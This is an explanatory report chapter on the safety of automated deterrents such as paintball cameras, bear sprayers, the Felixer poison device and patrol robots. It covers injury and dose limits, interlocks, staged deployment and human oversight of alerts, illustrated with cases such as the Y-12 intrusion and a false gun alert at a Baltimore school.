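Pepper balls are the projectiles in the police literature most similar to PaintCam's ammunition. They are plastic capsules of irritant or dye that officers fire from a compressed-air gun much like a paintball gun. Those filled with irritant affect people through both the impact and the chemical, as Eve's optional tear-gas projectiles would.

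A standard paintball weighs about 3 grams and leaves the gun at up to about 90 metres per second, so its energy is

½ × 0.003 × 90² ≈ 12 joules

A US Army pilot study from 1977 put the threshold for extensive damage at about 120 joules, ten times the energy of a paintball. But the Army had tested rubber balls about an inch wide, and INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights point out that the threshold ignores projectile size. A birdshot pellet 3 millimetres wide has only about 8 joules at the muzzle, yet birdshot can kill at close range because each pellet's energy falls on a small area. The pellet delivers about 120 joules per square centimetre of its cross-section, compared with about 5 for a paintball. A paintball is therefore much less likely to go through skin, and on most of an adult's body it leaves a bruise.

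Eyes are the main exception. A paintball is about 17 millimetres wide, small enough to fit inside the eye socket, so the surrounding bone may not stop it. Doctors have treated ruptured eyeballs and detached retinas after paintball hits, mainly in people without masks, which delivery drivers don't wear. The energy needed to destroy sight is still uncertain. *Risks and regulation of rubber scattershot in Switzerland*, a review of eye injuries from police projectiles, recommends that ballistics experts and eye doctors work it out together.

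A shot aimed at the chest, as in Eve's promotional video, can easily hit the head. At 10 metres, an aiming error of 2 degrees moves the point of impact by 35 centimetres. The ball takes at least 0.11 seconds to travel 10 metres and at least a third of a second to travel 30 metres, which gives a frightened person time to duck into its path. A gun that always fired at the height of an adult's chest would hit many schoolchildren in the face. However, a motorised mount's aim does not get worse under stress, as a police officer's does.

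A projectile hits harder at close range because it is fastest as it leaves the gun. For this reason, makers of police projectiles often set a minimum firing distance. For foam-tipped sponge rounds it is 10 to 15 metres, which is longer than many front gardens.

A small animal's whole body is vulnerable. A paintball that bruises a man's chest could break a cat's ribs. It could also kill a small bird, since it covers much of the bird's side. Shots that miss can also cause harm, because dogs that eat several unbroken paintballs can become seriously ill. The filling draws water into the gut and upsets the balance of salts in the blood.

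### The same dose in different bodies

Error rates alone can be misleading about which animals are in most danger. For example, every cartridge of the Felixer's poison gel holds the same dose, 8 milligrams of sodium fluoroacetate, usually called 1080. Rickards and colleagues compared this amount with the median lethal dose, which kills half of the animals that receive it. Dividing 8 milligrams by the median lethal dose per kilogram gives the body weight at which one cartridge has an even chance of killing an animal.

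| Animal | Median lethal dose (mg per kg) | Weight at which one cartridge equals it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasmanian devil | 4.2 | 1.9 kg |
| Common wombat | 1.5 | 5.3 kg |
| Eastern grey kangaroo | 0.29 | 28 kg |

The Felixer mistook Tasmanian devils for targets more than three times as often as kangaroos, but a single hit is much more dangerous to a kangaroo. One cartridge exceeds the median lethal dose for a 20-kilogram kangaroo. An 8-kilogram adult devil would have to swallow the contents of more than four cartridges to reach the median lethal dose for its species. Even a young devil weighs more than 1.9 kilograms by the time it leaves its mother, so one cartridge would give it less than that dose.

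The calculation assumes the animal licks off and swallows the whole dose. Nobody knows whether non-target animals would do this, because Rickards and colleagues used unarmed devices. Repeated doses could also kill a large devil, but of the 38 wild devils the team could tell apart by their markings, only two appeared more than once. More devices in an area would make repeat hits more likely, unless being hit by the gel taught the animals to stay away.

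An animal that survives the poison can still be harmed. Most of the poison leaves a mammal's body within 8 to 24 hours, but in that time the animal may retch, have seizures or lose its coordination. It may then be unable to avoid a car or fight off a dog, and its dependent young may suffer too.

A non-lethal deterrent can harm a small child more than an adult. The child breathes roughly twice as much air per kilogram, so the same cloud of irritant delivers a larger dose for the child's size. A device that sprays one child in 1,000 could do more harm than one that sprays two healthy adults in 1,000.

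### Harm without contact

A deterrent can cause harm without touching anyone. For example, someone on a ladder may fall when a siren goes off. In crowds, panic can be deadlier than the weapon itself. Haar and colleagues list four stampedes in Africa that followed the use of chemical irritants and killed at least 89 people in total.

An animal that flees uses energy, loses feeding time, and may run across a road or into a fence. A bird that leaves its nest exposes its eggs to cold and to crows, and repeated disturbance can make it abandon them. A doe may stay away from her hidden fawn. If the disturbance continues, animals may stop using the area, which could defeat the purpose of a device on conservation land. Bears driven from one orchard may move to the next.

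A siren that correctly sounds at a boar also disturbs other animals within earshot, so a deterrent can cause this kind of harm without a classification error. The siren affects about 3 hectares if animals react to it up to 100 metres away, and nearly 13 hectares if they react up to 200 metres away.

Few studies have measured these effects. *Animal Interaction with Autonomous Mobility Systems* (Tran, Parker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 papers on animals and machines such as self-driving cars, drones and delivery robots. It identified stress, avoidance and problems for guide dogs and other service animals as concerns, but only nine of the papers had studied animals' encounters with machines directly. The review also left out machines built for conservation or smart farming, so it mainly covers unintended disturbance, whereas deterrents disturb animals on purpose. A deterrent that frightened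 a guide dog could leave a blind person in the street without guidance.

### Why animals stop being afraid

Habituation is the gradual loss of a response to something that turns out to have no consequences. If a fox runs from a flashing light for several nights and nothing follows the flash, the fox stops running. Birds usually habituate to a scaring device within days and sometimes within hours, according to Aberystwyth University.

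Makers can respond by making the deterrent less predictable. In an American trial, a laser that moved at random reduced the number of damaged ears of sweet corn by 33% over three years, and the researchers saw no habituation. In the Taiwanese trial, the laser switched on when the camera detected a wild bird. The daily repulsion rate was 40.3%, but the birds habituated. The trials involved different birds and sites, so comparing them can't prove that randomness explains the difference in habituation. Software can also learn which sequences of sounds birds find hardest to get used to. In small trials, these sequences protected fruit from captive birds for up to 46% longer than other sound patterns.

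The other response is a stronger deterrent, such as Hyke's bear spray. An animal that keeps approaching a flashing light learns that the light is harmless, whereas a painful deterrent hurts the animal each time it approaches. Makers also have a commercial reason to prefer stronger deterrents. A farmer who sees a bear eating under a flashing light will complain to the maker, while a false discharge may harm a passer-by who is not a customer.

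Classification errors can speed up habituation. Each time a siren sounds at a raccoon dog, any bear nearby hears it too and learns that no harm follows. If the maker then replaces the siren with spray but keeps the same classifier, the device will make as many mistakes as before, and each will do more harm.

### A light that chases coyotes

Movement can make a mild deterrent more effective without making it more painful. Breck, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating robotics into wildlife conservation*, tested this on captive coyotes in Utah. They mounted a Foxlight, a commercial lamp that flashes coloured lights at random, on a remote-controlled car about 50 centimetres long. In each pen they marked out a square about 4 metres on each side and placed three meat baits inside it and three a metre beyond its far corners. They recorded how long the baits lasted, up to 60 minutes.

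Thirteen pairs of coyotes spent one night with no device and one with the car parked and its light flashing. For seven of the pairs, the car then drove a fixed route around the square every three minutes. For the other six, it drove towards any coyote that came within about 5 metres of the square.

| Treatment | Baits left inside the square | Baits left outside |
|---|---|---|
| No device | 0 of 39 | 0 of 39 |
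| Light, car standing still | 5 of 39 | 0 of 39 |
| Light, fixed route | 12 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| Light, car reacting to coyotes | 15 of 18 | 11 of 18 |

Inside the square, the light saved one bait in eight when it stood still and five in six when it moved towards the coyotes. Moving the light towards the coyotes also protected most of the baits outside the square, which neither of the other treatments did. When the car followed a fixed route, coyotes quickly learned to take baits while it was driving away from them.

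The difference is large, but it comes from only 13 pairs, and the six baits in a pen were not independent. The team also excluded three pairs that were too shy to approach with people nearby. The remaining coyotes were bolder and more used to taking the baits, so wild coyotes might be easier to frighten.

Two limits matter more for real devices. First, Breck and colleagues tested each pair only once with each treatment and did not study habituation, so the advantage of movement might fade after a week. Second, a person drove the car, so the experiment shows what a moving deterrent can do when a human identifies the animal and decides how to react. An automatic version would have to do both itself, and if it mistook a toddler for a coyote, it would keep driving towards the child until they moved away.

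## Limits built into the device

Even with a sensible threshold, a device will sometimes fire at the wrong body. Bounded action means limiting in advance what the device can do, so that a wrong decision causes only limited harm. If a device can discharge at most N times before someone visits it, and one discharge can do at most harm h, the total cannot exceed

H = N × h

This formula does not include the classifier's error rate, so an owner can estimate H before the first night of use. Showing that an error rate is low, by contrast, takes thousands of passes. The bound covers only direct harm, not indirect harm such as a fall from a ladder or a deer bolting into traffic.

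Physical limits are the most dependable because they work even when the software fails. A small tank, for example, can't spray more than it holds. A software setting that stops a spray after one second may share a processor with the classifier, so one crash can disable both.

### Energy and dose

An electric fence has no classifier and shocks any person or animal that touches it, so its safety depends almost entirely on limits on its pulses. ELECSA's *What are the installation requirements for electric fence controllers?* (2018) lists the limits in the British and European standard for energisers, the units that supply the pulses. A pulse may carry at most 5 joules and last at most 10 milliseconds, and the fence may deliver at most one pulse a second. Typical pulses are much shorter, at 0.1 to 0.3 milliseconds, according to the veterinary case report *Status Epilepticus After Electrocution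 Injury in a Dog*. Pulses this short don't lock the muscles, so the animal can step away before the next one.

The device's output has to stay under the cap even in the worst conditions. IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2018), the international standard for these energisers, defines a test load with a 500-ohm resistor and a variable resistor. The tester adjusts the variable resistor until the 500-ohm resistor receives as much energy as possible. A comparable test for a bear sprayer would use a full can on a hot day, when the pressure is highest, and measure the dose at the shortest distance.

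Energy alone is a poor guide to injury. *A General Approach to Achieving Stability and Safe Behavior*, a paper on robots that touch people, argues that designers must limit the rate of energy transfer as well as the amount. A two-second squirt of 0.4 litres of water at 7.7 metres per second carries about 12 joules, the same as a paintball, but the paintball delivers its energy in less than a thousandth of a second and to a much smaller area.

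A timer can't limit the dose if the valve jams open. If a bear-spray valve meant to open for one second sticks, it can empty the can and release up to ten times the intended dose. A chamber that holds only one burst and refills slowly would prevent this. Doses from separate devices can also add up, which is why ELECSA advises against connecting two energisers to one fence. For the same reason, two sprayers should not cover the same spot. The dose limit also has to be set for the smallest person or animal likely to be hit.

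### Range and firing zone

A fixed firing zone protects walkers on a nearby path even if the classifier mistakes them all for bears, provided the path is beyond the deterrent's reach. The Tibetan sprayer's jet reaches about 3 metres beyond the distance at which the device can recognise a bear, so it could hit a person the device had not detected.

Rickards and colleagues set the Felixer's detection range at each site so that it would not react to vegetation or to animals beyond the reach of its gel. They used a range of between 2.5 and 4 metres in the wild, and usually 1 metre in sanctuary enclosures.

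On a fixed device, metal stops can keep the nozzle from turning towards a door. Wind can still carry spray out of the zone, and the stops don't help if someone knocks the whole post out of line. Turning the post by 30 degrees moves the end of a 6-metre jet by about 3 metres.

A drone is not fixed in one place, so its boundary usually exists only in software. The deer-deterrent drone built by Temesgen and colleagues uses a geofence, a boundary drawn on a digital map. The map of the 13-acre (5-hectare) farm marks the perimeter, the tall trees, a house, a greenhouse and the charging stations. The route planner places waypoints 38 metres apart, drops any that are too close to an obstacle, and removes any stretch of route that passes near one.

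These rules keep the drone away from the greenhouse but not from someone picking beans, because the map shows only fixed objects. The planner can also produce incomplete routes. With two drones sharing the farm, its two main algorithms found a route that visited every waypoint and returned to the charger in 19 and 18 of 30 runs. With one drone, they did so in 28 and 26. A separate check before take-off could reject the incomplete routes.

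A separate software controller, which learns by trial and error in a simulated farm, decides whether to chase a deer. Temesgen and colleagues list rewards for covering the field, driving off deer and saving the battery, but mention none for keeping away from people. Field tests of the controller were still under way when they published, and they report no figure for how reliably the drone stays inside its boundary.

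A geofence also does not confine the deer. The farmer who worked with the team had noticed that deer scared off his fields run to other places where they remember finding food.

### Number and timing of discharges

Without a limit, a device that repeatedly mistook a gardener for a bear would keep spraying him until the can was empty. The Felixer holds 20 cartridges, so it can fire at most 20 times before someone reloads it.

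With a limit like this, false discharges can leave the device unable to fire when its intended target appears. Rickards and colleagues warn that where rabbits are abundant, misclassifying them could use up cartridges and cancel the benefit for cat control. Similarly, a bear sprayer that uses its night's allowance on raccoon dogs can't spray a bear that arrives later that night. The limit also doesn't prevent one animal from taking several of the 20 hits.

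A pause between discharges gives a person or animal time to leave if they are able to. ELECSA warns that repeated pulses endanger a person or animal entangled in an electric fence. At the maximum pulse rate and energy, one minute of entanglement means 60 pulses and up to 300 joules.

Some animals get stuck on electric fences because of how they defend themselves. A pangolin, a scaly anteater, curls into a ball when something hurts it, and it can curl around the wire. *Shocking levels of pangolin deaths from electric fences* (Mongabay, 2023), a commentary from South Africa, describes fences whose shocks are too weak to kill the animal outright but keep it curled around the wire for days until it dies. Lowering the energy of each pulse would not free a pangolin caught this way.

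*Tortoise mortality along fence lines in the Karoo region of South Africa* found that electric fences made up 4% of the fences surveyed but accounted for 56% of the leopard tortoise deaths. If both shares refer to length of fence, electric fences killed roughly 30 times as many tortoises per kilometre as other fences. The paper recommends a minimum height for the lowest live wire and "escape" periods, when a random timer or a thermostat switches off the current.

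The Mongabay commentary puts the minimum height at 30 centimetres, which would let most small animals pass underneath. Ray Jansen, a pangolin specialist, recommends the same height in Daily Maverick (2024). The newspaper reports that some provincial authorities still insist on a lower wire, at about the height of a pangolin's chest, and that livestock farmers may need a different solution because they also have to keep out jackals.

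These cases suggest that a sprayer or siren should stop and call someone if a person or animal is still there after two discharges, because they may be unable to leave.

### Interlocks and doing nothing

An interlock blocks discharge without relying on the classifier. It might be a switch on a gate, a key, a clock or a light beam at a chosen height. The Felixer's top beam, for example, blocks discharge when an upright adult breaks it. A second image model that looks for people is less independent, because it can fail on the same pictures as the first.

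The IEC standard defines an electric security fence as one with a physical barrier at least 1.5 metres high. The barrier stops people from touching the live wires by accident, so the fence doesn't have to distinguish passers-by from burglars. Electric fences for animals don't need this barrier, and Trinidad and Tobago's *Electric Fence Requirements* (Government Electrical Inspectorate Division, 2021) forbids using them as security fences.

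The deer drone also has physical safeguards, which protect its battery. Its charging dock has 20-ampere fuses and a thermal fuse rated at 75 °C, all of which work without software. Temesgen and colleagues describe no comparable safeguard to stop the drone from chasing a person.

An interlock's wiring determines whether the device can still fire when the interlock fails. Suppose a light beam crosses the approach to a sprayer, and the sprayer's valve has power only while light reaches the receiver. A dead lamp, a cut cable or a spider on the lens then prevents spraying. If the receiver has to send a "stop" signal when someone breaks the beam, the sprayer can still fire when the receiver is dead, even when someone is in the way.

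The device can be designed so that a failure keeps it from firing. A spring can hold the valve shut unless current opens it. A watchdog timer, a small separate circuit, can cut the power if a second passes without a signal from the software. If the heat sensor detects a warm body but the camera does not, the device should record the disagreement and not fire.

Owners may disable interlocks that annoy them, for example by taping down a gate switch that keeps shutting off the sprayer. A device that does nothing by default can also be dangerous if people depend on it. Parents who think a sprayer is guarding the orchard may let their children play there, so the device has to alert its owner when it is off.

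### A record of every discharge

After a first false discharge, a log can help someone prevent another. The Tibetan sprayer stored no pictures, so if it had mistaken a mastiff for a bear and sprayed it, the log would have listed a bear, with no image to show the error.

Users can upload the Felixer's photographs and beam timings to a shared database, which let Rickards and colleagues compare their small samples with records from across Australia. Their error rate for eastern grey kangaroos was nearly 7%, based on only 45 passes, while the database showed 1.6% for 8,419 kangaroo records. The lower national rate suggests that part of the 7% may have been due to chance, but it doesn't prove that the Tasmanian sites were safe.

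A useful log contains pictures from before and after the discharge, all sensor readings, the state of each interlock, the software version and whether the valve opened. Logs fail when the memory fills up, the clock is wrong or the software crashes before it writes the entry. Counting the cartridges can reveal an error, such as four missing cartridges when the log lists only three discharges.

### Warnings before a discharge

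Many designs escalate in stages. The device turns on a light or plays a voice warning, waits, and activates the deterrent only if the person or animal stays. This is a safeguard for a burglar or a curious teenager, since most people leave once they know they have been detected. It also gives a misidentified visitor a chance to walk away.

A simple escalation rule treats anyone who stays after the warning like a burglar who refuses to leave. But some people can't hear or understand the warning, a small child may walk towards the light to look at it, and a man who has fallen and broken his hip can't move.

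Even people who understand the warning may be too slow to leave in time. An adult walking at 1.5 metres per second needs 3.3 seconds to leave a zone whose edge is 5 metres away. With the five-second countdown in PaintCam's video, that leaves 1.7 seconds to notice the warning, understand it and turn round. Someone with a walking frame who moves at 0.5 metres per second needs ten seconds for the walk alone.

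Tran and colleagues describe a survey that asked more than 200 dog owners about their dogs' first meeting with a delivery robot. Of the dogs, 61% stayed neutral, 8% avoided the robot and 9% reacted aggressively, and many of those that reacted badly did not get used to it. Researchers interviewed by Tran and colleagues said that machines may signal in colours an animal can't see or at pitches that hurt its ears. Blind people have described stand-offs on pavements in which neither the guide dog nor the robot gave way. If such a robot had a countdown, the dog would still be standing there when it ended.

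There is still a good argument for warning animals. If the same sound always comes just before the spray, a bear can learn to leave when it hears the sound and avoid being sprayed again. Whether an animal can avoid the pain also matters ethically. *Attitudes towards the Potential Use of Aversive Geofencing Devices*, which discusses shock collars for wild elephants, lists avoidability among the disputed points about using shocks on pets and livestock. But the warning works only if the bear survives the first spraying, has a clear way out, and hears the sound only when spray will follow.

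A safer rule is to discharge only if the person or animal moves closer to the protected object after the warning. This spares a man who can't move because of a broken hip and a dog that freezes. It also spares an intruder who stands still, though he remains lit and in view of the camera. The rule doesn't protect a child who walks towards the light, so the discharge still has to be mild enough for a child.

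### What standards and tests cover

Existing safety standards for outdoor machines leave out some of the people and animals most at risk. The IEC standard for fence energisers generally doesn't cover unsupervised use by young children or infirm people, or young children playing with the equipment.

Standards for service robots have a wider gap. According to Tran and colleagues, the 2014 edition of ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, sets requirements for safe operation near people but does not address the safety of bystanders. It groups pedestrians and animals under the generic term "safety-related objects". That may be adequate for a robot that only has to avoid collisions, but pepper spray affects people and animals differently from inanimate objects.

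Tests of robotic lawnmowers are a better model because they measure injury directly. Tran and colleagues cite an experiment by Rasmussen and colleagues in which many mowers failed to detect hedgehogs and badly damaged them, especially small ones. Rasmussen's team ran 18 models into dead hedgehogs. None detected a hedgehog without touching it, and none detected dependent young weighing less than 200 grams, but some models caused no damage. The team later tested 19 models and used the results to design a standard safety test.

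In a test like this, a mower that never recognises a hedgehog can still pass if it only pushes the animal aside. A similar test for deterrents would place dummies of the smallest likely bodies, such as a crawling child, a cat and a hedgehog, at the closest possible distance and measure what reaches their eyes, skin and lungs. It would not show how live subjects react, such as a hedgehog running away or curling up, or a child panicking.

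### Deploying in stages

Some of these limits depend on the site, so the owner has to survey it before arming the device. Rickards and colleagues recommend surveying the species present before using an armed Felixer, and avoiding the season when small young animals are about. A survey for a security device also has to cover people, who might include the postwoman, children who cut through the hedge, and pickers who come for three weeks in September and work bent over.

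The next stage is to test the device in silent mode at the site where it will be used. It runs with its final position, range and settings but can't discharge, and someone checks each decision against the pictures. Rickards and colleagues used silent mode in all their trials, so no Tasmanian devils were poisoned when they found that the Felixer would target them. Testing at a different site would miss local problems, such as a rock in front of a beam or a bush that moves in the wind.

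Silent mode can't show how people or animals physically react to the deterrent, and it records only the people who come by during the trial. The device should go back to silent mode after a software update, a change of season or the addition of a flower bed.

When the owner arms the device, it starts with the weakest deterrent. If a lamp keeps the foxes away, the site never needs water or noise. The main objection is that animals that get used to the lamp may also respond less to the next deterrent. This is a real drawback, but a device that started with its strongest deterrent would also be using it when it made its first misclassifications at the site.

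### An illustrative specification

The following specification, which is illustrative and untested, is for a device that keeps foxes away from a hen run at night. The household has a two-year-old child, a dog and two cats, and a public footpath passes 9 metres from the device.

| Limit | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrents | A steady lamp, then water | A child hit by mistake gets wet but breathes no irritant. A steady lamp doesn't flash, so it avoids the seizure risk of a strobe. |
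| Energy | Water from an open tank 3 metres above the nozzle, 0.2 litres a second for 2 seconds | The jet pushes with about 1.5 newtons, the weight of an apple. Without a pump, no fault can raise the pressure. |
| Range | About 6 metres, from a fixed nozzle that points away from the house | Water falling 3 metres can't shoot much further than 6, so the footpath stays dry except in strong wind. |
| Number of discharges | Five a night, from a 2-litre tank that the farmer refills by hand | If the valve sticks open, the tank runs dry in about ten seconds. |
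| Pause | 60 seconds, and no third squirt within 10 minutes | A body that is still there after two squirts may be unable to leave. |
| Height interlock | A light beam 60 centimetres above the ground across the approach. Breaking it cuts power to the valve for 10 minutes. | A fox walks underneath. An adult or a standing toddler breaks the beam. |
| Door interlock | No power to the valve while the house door is open and for 15 minutes afterwards | This covers a crawling child, who would pass under the beam. |
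| Cold interlock | A thermostat cuts power to the valve below 5 °C | Wet skin and icy ground are the main dangers of a squirt. |
| Hours | 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. | Few people cross the yard then. |
| Escalation | Lamp for 10 seconds, then water only if the body moves closer to the hens | A person who has fallen, or an animal that freezes, stays dry. |
| Default | A spring holds the valve shut unless the heat sensor and the camera agree. A light in the kitchen shows when the device is off. | A fault leaves the hens unguarded, and the farmer knows to shut them in. |
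| Log | Pictures from 5 seconds before each trigger to 10 seconds after the response, with all sensor and interlock readings | The water level shows whether the log has missed a squirt. |

The farmer first spends two weeks recording who and what crosses the yard at night, then runs the device in silent mode for 28 nights. If ten people, pets and other non-targets pass each night, the test covers 280 passes. Even if the device makes no errors in that time, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1.1%, or roughly three wrong squirts a month. The farmer might accept that rate for water, but it would be far too high for pepper spray, which would need a much longer test.

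The lamp then runs alone for two weeks, and the farmer connects the water only if foxes keep coming. Under these limits, the worst the device can do in one night is spray someone with 2 litres of cold water in the dark, which may make them slip. A solid henhouse with a door that closes at dusk would stop most foxes without a classifier, so the farmer should try that first.

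## Human oversight of detection and action

The farmer in this example checks every decision during the silent test, but once the water is connected, the device acts alone while the farmer sleeps. Apart from any legal duty, a person who oversees the device's actions could catch mistakes that no interlock covers. How many they catch depends mostly on when they can intervene and how long they have.

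### Three arrangements

Under *human confirmation*, the device discharges only after a person approves. Under a *human veto*, it discharges unless a person stops it in time, so an unanswered alert leads to a discharge. Under *later review*, the device discharges on its own and a person checks the record afterwards.

Later review protects people better the sooner someone looks. On the busy path in the earlier example, the Tibetan sprayer would hit about 18 people a month, so an owner who checked the record once a week would find about four people who had been sprayed each time. If the device locked itself after every discharge until someone had looked at the pictures, it would spray one person before the owner found out. AIBeS relies on later review by its trial partners, who study the logs.

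### Robots, drones and phone alerts

Undaunted, a security company in Atlanta, runs four-legged patrol robots at apartment complexes, car parks and building sites. According to Hoodline's *Atlanta Robo Dog Stalks Castleberry Hill, Sends Trespassers Running* (2026), staff at a remote monitoring centre verify an alert before they send a robot, and an operator can then take control. In International Business Times UK's *New Robotic Security 'Dog' Patrols Atlanta*, the company's founder, Bryan Dinner, says a person is having a conversation on the other side of every robot. This is close to human confirmation, and it has an advantage over a yes-or-no button because someone the operator has misjudged can explain themselves. In Hypepotamus' *Undaunted, A New Startup From The Atlanta Ventures Studio, Takes on Security*, Dinner says the operator may help a lost person find the way out of a restricted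 area.

Undaunted has also limited the harm a wrong decision can cause. Its robots carry a loudspeaker and a 120-decibel alarm, and Hoodline's *Robot Dogs Run Down Car Thief at West Midtown's Columbia Crest* (2026) quotes Dinner as promising never to put offensive weapons on them. Tenants and a property manager report less crime since the robots arrived, but their impressions don't show how many innocent people the operators challenged.

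Guards handle the response when another patrol robot, the DroneDog, is used. ASIS International describes an incident in which a woman cut through a fence with bolt cutters, threw rocks at the robot and tried to push it over. An operator watching the video alerted on-site guards, and she fled without the copper cable she had tried to steal.

Terra Drone's bear-spray drone has a human pilot. SoraNews24 reports a demonstration in Ishinomaki, in northern Japan, in which the drone flew above a man in a bear costume and sprayed straight down. The city planned to have contractors fly such drones from spring 2026. The demonstration tested whether the drone could reach and spray a target, but not whether the pilot could identify one, because everyone there knew the target was a man in a costume.

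Identifying the target may be the harder part for a drone pilot. Thubron's *Pepper spray drones are Japan's newest tool against bear attacks* reports that the pilot can be 500 metres to 1 kilometre away, while the spray works at 5 to 10 metres. The pilot therefore depends on the drone's camera, and branches that hide a crouching person from a classifier also hide them from the pilot. Unlike with a fixed device, though, the pilot can hover the drone and look again from another side.

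PaintCam Eve can operate with or without human confirmation. Core77 describes a mode in which the camera alerts the owner's phone and the owner decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, an owner who happened to be watching would have only the five-second countdown in which to switch the gun off.

The owner also gets a phone alert when a stranger appears beside someone the camera recognises, Global News reports. In the promotional video, as Popular Science describes it, a man watching the livestream spares his daughter's boyfriend after she waves frantically at the camera. A new babysitter who arrived alone would have nobody to signal that she was welcome, and in automatic mode she would face the countdown.

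CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* reports that schools in Colorado, Florida and Georgia are adding pepper-spray drones that pilots in Texas steer through the hallways.

### How much time a check takes

If a check takes t seconds and the person or animal approaches at speed v, they cover a distance of

d = v × t

before anyone has approved anything. An owner has to notice the alert, unlock the phone, study the picture and tap a button, which might take 15 seconds. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 21 metres in that time. The table gives distances for other speeds, all of them approximate.

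| Who approaches | Speed | In 5 seconds | In 15 seconds | In 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person walking | 1.4 m/s | 7 m | 21 m | 84 m |
| Bear walking | 1.5 m/s | 8 m | 23 m | 90 m |
| Person running | 5 m/s | 25 m | 75 m | 300 m |
| Bear charging | 14 m/s | 70 m | 210 m | 840 m |

These distances must be added to the distance at which the device has to act. A sprayer that must fire before a bear comes within 5 metres has to detect the bear nearly 28 metres away to allow a 15-second check. AIBeS recognises a bear at about 15 metres at night, which leaves under 7 seconds for the check. The Tibetan device fires 0.2 seconds after it detects a bear at about 10 metres, so nobody could check the detection first.

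An operator could not check a charging bear in time, because few orchards offer the 210 metres of clear view that would require. Someone facing a charge needs bear spray in their hand. But many targets stay in place for several minutes, such as a bear eating persimmons or a thief working through a row of parked cars. Undaunted says its operators deter a would-be criminal in under five minutes. That would be far too slow for someone running at a door, but it may be fast enough in a car park, where the delay might mean another broken window.

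An early warning from a cheaper sensor can give an operator more time to respond. In the Inabe trial, the laser scanners reached about 40 metres further than the cameras. An animal walking at 1.5 metres per second would cover that distance in about 27 seconds. If the laser alert went to an operator, they could already be watching the screen when the animal came within camera range.

One operator can watch many sites only if alerts seldom coincide. Suppose a monitoring centre covers 100 orchards, each of which sends five alerts over a ten-hour night. The operator gets 50 alerts an hour and spends 15 seconds on each, or 12.5 minutes of every hour. Even if the alerts come at random, about one in five will arrive while the operator is still busy with another. In practice more would overlap, because alerts would bunch together at dusk, when bears and fruit pickers are both about.

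### When nobody answers

The choice between confirmation and veto matters most when the operator is asleep, busy or without a signal. Suppose an operator oversees the Tibetan sprayer on the busy path, answers 60% of alerts in time and judges 98% of those correctly.

| Arrangement | People sprayed per month | Bears sprayed, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Later review only | 17.6 | 2.8 |
| Human veto | 7.3 | 2.8 |
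| Human confirmation | 0.2 | 1.7 |

With the veto, about seven people a month still get pepper spray in their eyes, nearly all of them because nobody answered. Requiring confirmation reduces that to about one person every five months, but leaves one more bear in the orchard each month. Confirmation is usually worthwhile for irritant spray or paintballs, because a missed bear can be sprayed another night, but waiting for a person to confirm a lamp would waste time.

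The confirmation figure assumes that the operator judges the pictures that fooled the software at least as accurately as other pictures. This is optimistic, because a person stooping in a dark coat may look like a bear to both the software and the operator. If the operator misjudged 20% of the pictures that fooled the software, the device would spray about two people a month.

### Frequent false alarms

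On that path, the operator gets about six false alerts for every real one. In laboratory experiments, many people respond to alarms roughly as often as the alarms have been correct, so they ignore most alarms from a system that is usually wrong. People searching images also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Someone watching a screen where little happens starts to miss things within about half an hour.

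On 28 July 2012, three protesters cut through three fences at the Y-12 National Security Complex, a nuclear site in Tennessee, and reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium. They defaced the building and beat on its wall with a hammer before the guards stopped them. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found that the guards knew at once that several alarms had gone off, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look.

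The people who could have checked made several mistakes. One officer silenced a local alarm without looking out of the nearby viewing glass. Another searched the area with a movable camera, which procedures did not allow for this purpose, and failed to notice the intruders on screen. A fixed camera that covered the spot had been broken for about six months. When the officer sent to the scene finally arrived, he did not notice the protesters until they walked up to his vehicle and surrendered.

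Officers who heard the hammering assumed it came from maintenance workers. The officers told the inspectors that these workers often turned up at night without notice. The agency that runs the site questioned this account, and the inspectors couldn't fully reconcile the two versions. If the officers were right about the workers, their guess was a sensible use of the base rate, since most people hammering on that wall at night would have had permission.

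It is less certain whether false alarms had dulled the guards' response. One senior security official told the inspectors after the event that, in his or her opinion, false alarms combined with the practice of sending officers to make up for broken equipment may have led to complacency. The inquiry doesn't mention wildlife. A trade press article, ExchangeMonitor's *Air Force Base Dealing with Squirrely Perimeter Defense Problem* (2014), attributes Y-12's high false alarm rate partly to animals tripping sensors. A later audit, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015), attributes it to old sensors and wiring that worked badly with a new, more sensitive alarm system. The case is therefore decent evidence that guards can respond badly to real alarms at a site with many false ones, but weak evidence that animals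 were the reason.

The audit also found that, over 27 months from May 2012, false and nuisance alarms made up more than 35% of all the alarms operators handled in an average month. Operators said the repeated distraction made them less efficient. *Y-12 security update outlines improvements since July 28 intrusion* (Huotari, 2013) quotes the site's claim of a "significant reduction" in such alarms after repairs. The finding and the claim can both be true, since the audit's average includes the months before the repairs. In the bear example, about 86% of the alerts are false, a far higher share than at Y-12.

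Fewer false alarms and a better display would both help. The plant's contractor later told the government that the sequence of alarms "suggested a pathway was being followed", according to documents reported by the Chattanooga Times Free Press. Operators who clear alarms one at a time can easily miss such a pattern, but they might notice it on a map that shows the alarms together. The map has to be simple, though. The auditors found that Y-12's maps slowed operators down by showing too many unnecessary things, such as parking lots.

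### Trusting an alert too much

A person can also act on a machine's alert when they should have dismissed it. On 20 October 2025, Omnilert software analysing camera images at Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, sent an alert that a student might have a gun. The student, 16-year-old Taki Allen, had a bag of crisps. Allen told WMAR that about eight police cars arrived and officers pointed guns at him (*State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*).

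The human check worked, but it did not prevent a police response. According to the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the software sent the alert at 7:04 p.m., and three reviewers, one of them from the police, had cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal still reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. Police arrived at 7:23.

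The Baltimore Banner explains how this happened, citing an investigation by Maryland's inspector general for education. Fifteen people received the alert. The principal opened it from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the picture. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone could miss the separate text cancelling the alert. The principal noticed that text only after talking to police, who had already cleared the grounds. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people get alerts, replacing the texts with an app that shows everyone the same information, and training senior staff and police twice a year.

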